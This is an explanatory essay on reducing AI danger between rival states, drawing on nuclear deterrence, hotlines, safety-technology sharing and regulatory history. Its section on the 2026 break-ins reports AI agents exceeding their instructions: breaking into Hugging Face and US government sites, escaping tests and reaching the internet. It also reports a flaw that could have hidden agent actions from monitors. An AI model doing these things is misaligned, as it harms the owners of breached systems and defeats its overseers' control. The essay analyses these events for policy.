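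## Reducing danger between rivals without a treaty

Governments that cannot agree on limits or inspections can still make wars and accidents less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened each other with retaliation, set up ways to talk in a crisis, and shared a few ideas for keeping weapons safe. They could do this despite trusting each other very little because neither side had to give up a weapon.

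### What nuclear deterrence depends on

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from acting. A state can deter by denial, making the adversary doubt that it can achieve its aims without unacceptable losses, or by punishment, threatening to penalise it afterwards. Nikita Lalwani draws roughly this distinction in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Mutual assured destruction is deterrence by punishment. Each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither gains by attacking.

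Deterrence requires enough weapons to survive an attack. In 1968 the Pentagon calculated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30% of the Soviet population and destroy about three-quarters of Soviet industry, and that 800 would destroy hardly any more industry. A state with 4,000 such warheads could therefore lose 90% of them and still deter an attack. Submarines and mobile launchers are the most likely to survive, and missile defences cannot yet stop the surviving warheads. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, by the newsletter writer pimpale, credits the United States with 44 interceptors that each work 55% of the time, enough to stop about 24 warheads. Pimpale thinks AI could make thousands of interceptors affordable, which is one reason a nuclear-armed state might still fear a rival's superintelligence.

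The victim also has to know who attacked. Satellites can detect the hot exhaust of a ballistic missile, and radar can trace its path. Finally, each side has to know what would trigger retaliation. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that a threat is credible only if the enemy expects to be punished for crossing a red line and not otherwise. An enemy that expects punishment either way has no reason to hold back.

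This system could lead to a war that nobody intended. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

- In November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack from a training exercise appeared on live American warning screens. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found nothing.
- In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made missiles appear on American screens, and bomber crews started their engines.
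- In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles, after sunlight reflecting off clouds had fooled their sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five.
- In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached them.

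Each time, somebody had either a second source of information or enough time to doubt the first. Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 39%.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply deterrence to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that a state that saw a rival trying to build superintelligence would sabotage the project. If every state expects this, none should try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

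The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run, then escalate to physical attacks on power supplies or data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as a dynamic that may soon exist, and they do not advocate attacks. They suggest that governments keep it stable by making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres far from cities.

A government can wait until it is sure it has been attacked before retaliating with nuclear weapons, but MAIM works by denial, so a state has to sabotage a rival's AI project before it succeeds. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research institute RAND argued in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that this could encourage states to strike early.

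A saboteur would also have trouble knowing when to act. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing or how well the research is going, as Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Suppose that one large training project in fifty is a bid for superintelligence, and that a government's spies recognise a real bid 90% of the time but mistake an ordinary project for one 5% of the time. Only about 27% of their alarms would be correct. A government that attacked on every alarm would mostly hit ordinary projects, and its rival would learn that holding back from superintelligence does not prevent attacks.

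Better spying would not settle where the threshold lies. Developers already use AI to speed up AI research, and nobody has agreed when that becomes a bid for superintelligence, whereas a nuclear explosion on a country's territory is unmistakable. David Abecassis of MIRI argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threshold needs to be clearer and early enough for others to respond. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended their approach the same year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Vague thresholds can deter, as when the United States avoids saying exactly what it would do if China attacked Taiwan, but they are safer when a government can watch events unfold before it responds. If the last steps to superintelligence took weeks, a government would have to guess instead of waiting to see what happened.

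Nuclear deterrence is more stable when each side's weapons are well protected, because neither then has to act quickly. MAIM needs AI projects to stay vulnerable, yet developers have good reasons to protect them from theft. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attack, a dangerously unstable situation. A government could partly avoid this by guarding its model weights closely and leaving its power lines exposed, but few legislatures would knowingly fund a national project that a rival could switch off.

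Even successful sabotage may cause only a delay, because a developer can restart a spoiled training run from a saved copy. *Against racing to AGI* calls it implausible that deterrence would halt AI permanently, though it could slow the most advanced projects. Two attacks on nuclear programmes also failed to end them. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, broke about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran went on to install many more. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq put more effort into its bomb programme and hid it better.

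Stuxnet also shows how hard it can be to recognise an attack on software. Iranian engineers spent months without understanding why their centrifuges were failing. That confusion suits a saboteur who only wants delay, but sabotage does not deter a government that mistakes it for a technical fault. A government that does suspect an attack may blame the wrong country and retaliate against it.

MAIM is therefore more convincing as a prediction that racing will provoke sabotage than as a plan for keeping the peace. It might still gain time in an emergency, and *Against racing to AGI* treats deterrence as especially important to consider if strong evidence showed that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage was imminent. But deterrence works by threatening governments and the people who build a superintelligence, and a state has no obvious way to threaten the system itself once they have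 lost control of it.

### Talking during a crisis

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 showed how slowly two governments could communicate while their forces were on alert. On 26 October Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter that suggested a way to end the crisis. The full text took about twelve hours to reach Washington, and a tougher message followed before Kennedy had answered. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, later recalled giving his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. When Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, he had the decision broadcast on Radio Moscow to save time.

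The most dangerous misunderstanding may have happened at sea. On 27 October American destroyers dropped small practice charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The US government had told the Soviet government what the signal meant, but the crew apparently never received the explanation. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire, and a senior officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, helped persuade him not to.

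The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in August 1963. They chose teleprinters over telephones because written messages gave each side time to translate and think. Operators tested the line every hour. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the United States sent carrier aircraft to help. President Johnson used the line to tell Soviet leaders where the aircraft were going and why. Soviet ships nearby could watch the aircraft and check what he had said.

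A hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that it said was used for spying, the Pentagon said that China's defence minister had declined a call from his American counterpart.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 governed how American and Soviet warships behaved before a crisis began. The two navies had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, to signal their manoeuvres in an agreed code, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships. Dangerous encounters became much rarer. The two navies met every year to review complaints, and kept doing so when relations between their governments worsened in the early 1980s. The agreement did not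 limit either side's fleet, and it needed no inspectors because each captain could see what the other ship was doing.

Scientists gave the rival governments an unofficial way to exchange ideas. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who had resigned from Los Alamos, helped to organise the first Pugwash conference in 1957, which brought 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War to the Canadian village of Pugwash. Soviet participants needed official approval to attend, so they were not independent, but this meant that what they heard could reach Moscow. At a Pugwash meeting in 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic stations to detect underground nuclear tests. In December, Khrushchev took up the idea, but the governments still failed to agree on inspections. Pugwash's influence is hard to separate from that of everything else officials were hearing.

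The closest equivalent in AI is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines, including one against AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Scientists at such meetings can work out what a term like "incident" should mean before governments negotiate over it.

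### The channel between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. China may expect to gain similar insight into the United States, in which case both sides would have a reason to attend but reveal little.

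Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the discussion did not cover chip export controls. Trump and Xi approved the channel at their summit in Washington that week and agreed to continue a wider dialogue in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

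The channel lacks most of the details that would make it useful. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether an incident would mean a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI or a market crash. Published accounts of the Shenzhen summit on 19 November do not indicate that the leaders settled these questions.

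The summit of 18 and 19 November produced statements of intent:

- Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).
- The Chinese government promised more cooperation on AI and an action plan for the whole relationship. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) notes that it gave no details or timeline for the plan.
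- Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports.
- Trump announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would start.

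The military understanding covers more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but it is much less firm. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement from the talks. It is also unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, a question that Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises. The understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop either country from building a superintelligence.

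The choice of officials may also expose the channel to disputes over tariffs and chips. Bessent has access to the president, but China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the September talks as part of consultations on trade. A new American rule on chip exports took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China had threatened countermeasures. The Incidents at Sea agreement was better protected from such disputes because naval officers ran it and limited it to safety at sea.

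AI also creates a problem that did not arise with the Cold War hotline. In June an OpenAI model entered restricted parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal exercise, and OpenAI agents later broke into Hugging Face without instructions to do so. If an American agent got into a Chinese power grid in the same way, the US government might not know about it until China complained. Christopher LaRoche points out in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

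A government's message that an incident was an accident becomes convincing if it comes with something an attacker would not want to give, such as the AI agent's activity records, the addresses it is using and a way to shut it down. The message alone is not enough, because a real attacker would send the same one. Developers would need to keep those records and be able to provide them within minutes. The two governments could also agree to report any AI system that has entered the other's networks or escaped its developer's control, whether or not it has done harm. Officials would then not have to judge how serious an incident was before calling. Both ends of the hotline would need technical staff around the clock and regular tests.

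### Helping a rival to be safe

Rivals can also reduce accidents by sharing the technology that prevents them. A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from detonating until someone enters a code. The United States developed these locks after officials found American bombs on allied aircraft in Europe with very little to prevent theft or unauthorised launch. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them installed on nuclear weapons based in NATO countries. The locks protected Americans from their own side's mistakes, and Kennedy's advisers saw that Americans would be safer if Soviet weapons had them too.

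*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (Jeffrey Ding, 2024) examines why states sometimes share nuclear safety and security technology with rivals and sometimes refuse. It finds that much depends on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech or at a conference, but sharing a complex system requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, because much of what they know from experience isn't written down. That takes trust, and it may expose secrets about the weapons.

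In December 1962 a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described new American warhead locks in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. The Soviets needed only the basic idea, since their own engineers could design the locks. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American and Russian weapons laboratories cooperated on more complex problems, including the protection of nuclear material, and built trust through years of visits and joint projects. When China asked for help with warhead locks in the 1990s, the United States refused, fearing that helping would reveal too much about American weapon designs. Contacts between the two countries' laboratories ended in 1999 amid accusations of Chinese spying.

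A similar division applies to AI safety, though some methods fall between the two kinds.

| Safety method | What a rival would need | How to share it |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run if nobody answers an alarm | The idea | Publish it |
| Requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights | The idea | Publish it |
| Not punishing a model for admitting bad intentions in its written reasoning, since it may learn to hide them | The idea and the experiments behind it | Publish both |
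| Tests for help with biological weapons | Questions and answers that may be dangerous themselves | Publish the general method and keep the details among a few specialists |
| Tools for finding deception in a model's inner workings | Methods, plus experience of adapting them to each model | Joint research on models whose weights are already public |
| Monitoring of agents inside a company | Knowledge of the company's systems and their weak points | Share the principles only, unless trust improves |
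| Chips that report how their owners use them | Detailed designs that each side can search for hidden functions | Joint engineering over several years |

Published model weights give AI researchers an advantage that warhead designers never had. American and Chinese scientists can test a method on the same open model without either side revealing its best system. The method may not work on a more capable model, but the scientists can learn to work together before the stakes are higher.

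Sharing safety methods can also help a rival compete. A method for making AI follow instructions also makes it more useful, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the bomb more powerful. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on human judgements, partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into commercial products. Before sharing a method, a government therefore has to weigh how much it would speed up the rival against how much it would reduce the risk of an accident that could harm both countries.

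In September Trump ruled out opening up American AI to China because the United States was "leading by a lot". That position would prevent cooperation like that between American and Russian laboratories in the 1990s, but American developers could still publish simple safety ideas, as McNaughton did when relations with Moscow were much worse.

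## Choosing when to act and keeping restraint in place

A developer can publish a safety method in a day, but governments have usually taken years to turn a recognised danger into working rules. The table shows that delay for three older technologies. Its last two columns show how many times the length of task AI can handle would double in the same period, at the recent rate of about every four months and the earlier rate of every seven months.

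| Danger recognised | Rules in force | Delay | Doublings at four months | Doublings at seven months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA: scientists ask for a study of the risks, June 1973 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 3 years | 9 | 5 |
| Ozone: two chemists warn that common refrigerants could destroy it, June 1974 | Montreal Protocol, January 1989 | 14.5 years | 44 | 25 |
| Fission: news of the discovery reaches New York, January 1939 | Non-Proliferation Treaty, March 1970 | 31 years | 94 | 53 |

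Counting from Hiroshima would cut the nuclear delay to under 25 years, which is still about 74 doublings. For AI, the delay began no later than May 2023, when experts signed their joint statement on the danger. It has therefore already lasted longer than the biologists needed.

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues introduced the measure behind these figures in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software tasks and defined a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time. The four-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute tasks in March 2024, a model released a year later 90-minute tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6, a year after that, 12-hour tasks. Nine more doublings would bring the horizon to about three years of full-time work. Forty-four doublings would bring it to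 billions of years, so the trend has to break well before then. Rules that took as long as the Montreal Protocol would arrive after the trend had broken, whether AI had levelled off or become superintelligent.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Increasing the horizon by a given factor is also harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are only slightly harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. This makes Anthropic's first jump, from four minutes to 90, less impressive than it looks.

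A more serious objection is that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses internal company figures to calculate that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that the benchmark trend overstates OpenAI's figure by a factor of 33. If performance on real work improved at the benchmark rate, closing that 33-fold gap would take about five doublings, or 20 months, but Naam thinks it is improving much more slowly.

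OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports less reassuring results. Between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In both months, the rate was about ten percentage points lower on the tasks that were twice as long. A gain of 22 or 23 points therefore corresponds to roughly two doublings of task length in seven months, close to the benchmark rate. Both findings can be true if AI is getting better at long tasks faster than it is becoming dependable. An attacker who can keep trying does not need the dependable AI that employers need.

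### Whether disasters bring regulation

A disaster may lead governments to do less than many people expect. Hiroshima made the danger of atomic weapons very clear. Within a year the United States had passed a law putting its own atomic programme under civilian control, but the talks on international control failed.

The Cuban missile crisis made Kennedy and Khrushchev more willing to settle, and the hotline and the partial test ban followed within ten months. For the test ban, they already had a text to work from. Diplomats had been discussing a ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had proposed a draft of the partial ban two months before the crisis.

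The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until Swedish workers detected the fallout two days later. Five months after the explosion, IAEA members adopted two conventions, one on reporting accidents that could spread radiation across borders and one on emergency help. The agency's staff had already written guidelines on both subjects after Three Mile Island. The conventions required little of governments, and neither set safety standards for reactors. A treaty on reactor safety followed only in 1994, and it has no penalties.

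Other disasters led to much less. In 1977 a flu strain that had disappeared in the 1950s spread around the world. Its genes had hardly changed in 20 years, so it had probably come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Even so, governments agreed on no new rules for laboratories. After Covid-19 appeared, members of the World Health Organization took more than five years to adopt a pandemic agreement, and they left its rules for sharing virus samples to later talks. The biologists of the 1970s wrote their guidelines without a disaster to prompt them. A crisis seems to help most when someone has already drafted the rules and those rules do not require the main powers to give up much.

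### The AI break-ins of 2026

This year's break-ins by AI agents are the closest AI has come to a warning shot, an incident that does limited harm but shows that much greater harm is possible. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the break-in began in an internal test that prompted an unreleased model to attack software. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also escaped tests and broken into other organisations' systems.

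OpenAI agents also exceeded their instructions while gathering information from US government websites over the summer. They found access keys for Department of Education data, and in another case copied public information from the financial regulator and posted it elsewhere online, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026).

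Sceptics can call the Hugging Face attack a containment failure, since OpenAI had prompted the model to hack and the agents attacked the wrong target. That explanation fits the government website incidents much less well, because the agents there had an ordinary research task. But the website incidents did little known harm, so they alarmed the public less.

The companies changed their practices quickly, though OpenAI could reverse any of its changes without anyone's permission. It halted the development of its leading models twice in three months. The second halt lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That is about a tenth of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. During the halt, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown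 software flaws and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, separately found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed this weakness, but the two groups have not verified the repair. The company also reports that staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, with faster growth after the July attack.

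Congress has responded with several bills but has not yet passed any. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, two members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. The bill was still in committee in late November. It would probably not have covered the attack that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) reports a separate proposal for security standards. Lawmakers may add audits of recursive self-improvement to a third bill, the FRONTIER Act.

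At a Senate hearing in September, Republican Josh Hawley suggested that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Altman declined to testify, and that a non-profit has asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit. A warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, may have moved some senators more than the attacks did. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) reports that people close to talks on a bipartisan bill said his resignation was the main motive.

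The November elections gave Democrats both houses of Congress, and in one exit poll 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. President Trump still opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. By the seat counts in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), that requires at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives, even if every Democrat agrees. There is some Republican support, since seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting, might win enough votes.

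The break-ins have therefore served as warning shots inside the companies and in public debate, but they have not yet changed federal law. Nearly five months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure, about as long as governments took to adopt the two conventions after Chernobyl.

### Acting early or late

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change how it develops but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, workers and armed forces depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

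Whether to adopt a rule now or wait depends partly on how likely a late rule is to work. Suppose a technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 100 units. A rule adopted now would sacrifice 4 units of benefits and have an 80% chance of preventing the disaster, so the expected loss is 4 + (0.1 × 0.2 × 100), or 6 units. A government that waits will learn whether the danger is real, and will lose the 4 units only if it is. Waiting is better only if the late rule has more than a 44% chance of preventing the disaster. Two officials who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about timing if only one of them trusts the government to act fast later.

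Rules for AI may not work if they come late. Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue in *The Path to AI Arms Control* that restraints have to come before countries build AI into their security systems, and that AI moves too fast for the long negotiations of the Cold War. The industry also matters more to the economy each year, and WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that Trump regards it as an engine of the stock market. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) calls on governments to ban superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

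Waiting may not bring better evidence. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that outside evaluators can see inside the companies only as far as company policy allows. The article also reports that most people who fear an AI takeover expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. That would be enough time for rules made as fast as the NIH guidelines, but not for a treaty that takes as long as the Montreal Protocol did.

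The case against acting early is that a rule based on poor knowledge may restrict the wrong thing, as the limit in the 2023 pause letter might have done. The ozone negotiators handled this risk well by starting with modest cuts and requiring regular scientific reviews. They signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had proved that the chemicals it restricted caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and members agreed to much deeper cuts in 1990. Early action on AI also has more public support than the usual dilemma implies. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development.

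Governments can also make late action more likely to succeed by drafting an emergency law, deciding what evidence would bring it into force, and training the people who would apply it. They lose little by doing this if the danger turns out not to be real.

### Building the defences first

In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and four co-authors propose that governments and funders change the order in which technologies arrive, delaying those that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it. Technologies that reduce risk include safety technologies such as locks on warheads; defences such as vaccines; and substitutes that provide the same benefit with less danger, such as the refrigerants that replaced ozone-destroying chemicals. For AI, the equivalents might be tools for detecting deception, software that finds and repairs security flaws, and narrow systems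 that can design drugs but do little else.

This approach requires less from governments than a ban does. A funder can pay for a vaccine without its rivals' agreement, and the vaccine is useful even if nobody ever builds the weapon.

The main difficulty is predicting which technologies will reduce risk. An AI that finds security flaws helps whoever uses it first, and that can be an attacker. Defences also have to reach the people who need them. OpenAI's agents found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Its developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew that attackers could exploit it, but they released no new version until after OpenAI's warning, so most users went months without the fix. Finally, paying for defences does not slow the dangerous technology. If AI research keeps accelerating, the defences have to accelerate too.

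### What has kept restraint alive

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Deterrence explains much of this, but the United States also refrained in Korea and Vietnam, where its direct opponents had no nuclear weapons. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that leaders came to see these weapons as unacceptable, and that this belief limited what they would consider. Some leaders resented the taboo, and in 1953 Eisenhower's secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that they had to find a way to remove it. Other scholars think practical reasons mattered more, including a shortage of suitable targets and fear of setting a precedent.

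The taboo against using nuclear weapons may be weaker among the public than among officials. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2017) asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike on a city would save 20,000 American soldiers. A majority approved of the strike, even though it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians.

Mass movements have put pressure on leaders, usually for a few years at a time. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, called on both superpowers to freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. People could understand the demand without knowing anything about missiles. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York, and that November voters backed a freeze in eight of the nine states where it was on the ballot. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but no freeze followed. The movement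 probably made President Reagan keener to negotiate. It had largely faded by the time of the 1987 missile treaty, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 did more to make that treaty possible.

Permanent staffs keep working when public attention moves elsewhere. In 1961 Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, whose officials worked on the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty under several presidents. The IAEA had guidelines ready when Chernobyl exploded because it had employed people to write them during quiet years. But such bodies depend on politicians, who may see little need for them once the danger seems to have passed. Congress abolished the American agency in 1999 and moved its work to the State Department.

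### How restraint erodes

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Inspections and data exchanges under the treaty ended years before the limits did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of Covid-19 and never resumed. In February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation and the regular exchange of data ended, though Russia said it would respect the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments had already used, and it expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

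The Non-Proliferation Treaty is more durable, partly because its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. They met in New York in April and May 2026 to review it, after the previous two review conferences, in 2015 and 2022, ended without an agreed final document. Members remain bound by the treaty even if a review conference fails. But many members without nuclear weapons complain that the nuclear powers have neglected their promise to pursue disarmament, and the end of New START strengthens their case.

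### When restraint goes too far

Restraint can also last too long or cover too much. Nuclear power has killed far fewer people per unit of electricity than coal, even counting Chernobyl and Fukushima. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, and coal plants replaced much of their output. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha (2022) estimate that this cost society €3–8 billion a year, mostly from deaths due to air pollution. Excessive caution only partly explains why nuclear power stalled, because builders in many countries also ran far over budget.

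The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, although studies have found no good evidence that approved genetically modified crops are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. In 2000, researchers announced golden rice, which is genetically modified to contain a source of vitamin A. The Philippines allowed farmers to grow it in 2021, but a court there revoked the permit three years later. Opponents and regulators caused only part of the delay, because early versions also yielded poorly.

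The NIH rules on recombinant DNA avoided this outcome because an expert committee kept reviewing them, and scientists who wanted them relaxed could present evidence to the committee. Officials regulating crops and reactors faced blame for any accident they allowed but very little for benefits that never arrived. A ban on superintelligence would create the same incentive. The ban could do great harm if a safe superintelligence would have cured common diseases, but a later government could still lift it, whereas nobody could undo an extinction.

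### A halt that lasts for decades

Kissinger and Allison argue that no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. The United States is a partial exception because it renounced biological weapons in 1969, but it kept nuclear weapons that could deter a biological attack. A halt on superintelligence would therefore probably last only while governments feared losing control of the technology themselves.

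A halt on superintelligence would also have to be extremely reliable. If it had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have only a 40% chance of lasting 30 years. At 1% a year, the chance of lasting that long would be 74%. When an arms treaty collapses, there is time to negotiate another, but if a halt on superintelligence failed once, there might be no chance to restore it.

The older cases suggest some ways to lower that yearly risk. A halt should continue until its members agree to end it, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does, because a fixed expiry date gives any government that opposes it a chance to let it lapse. Inspections and data exchanges should have a separate legal basis, so that each side can still see what the other is doing if they quarrel over limits. A permanent scientific body should be required to recommend looser rules for systems that prove safe and to report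 the losses the halt causes, to avoid the mistakes made with crops and reactors.

A norm against building superintelligence would be harder to sustain than the norm against using nuclear weapons, because developers could approach superintelligence through many small improvements that each looked harmless. The norm would need a recognisable line, perhaps the one that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing against AI improving itself without human approval. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki also helped sustain the nuclear norm by telling people for decades what the bomb had done. If a halt on superintelligence succeeded, there would be no such disaster for survivors to describe, and people born after the halt began might see only the benefits they were missing.
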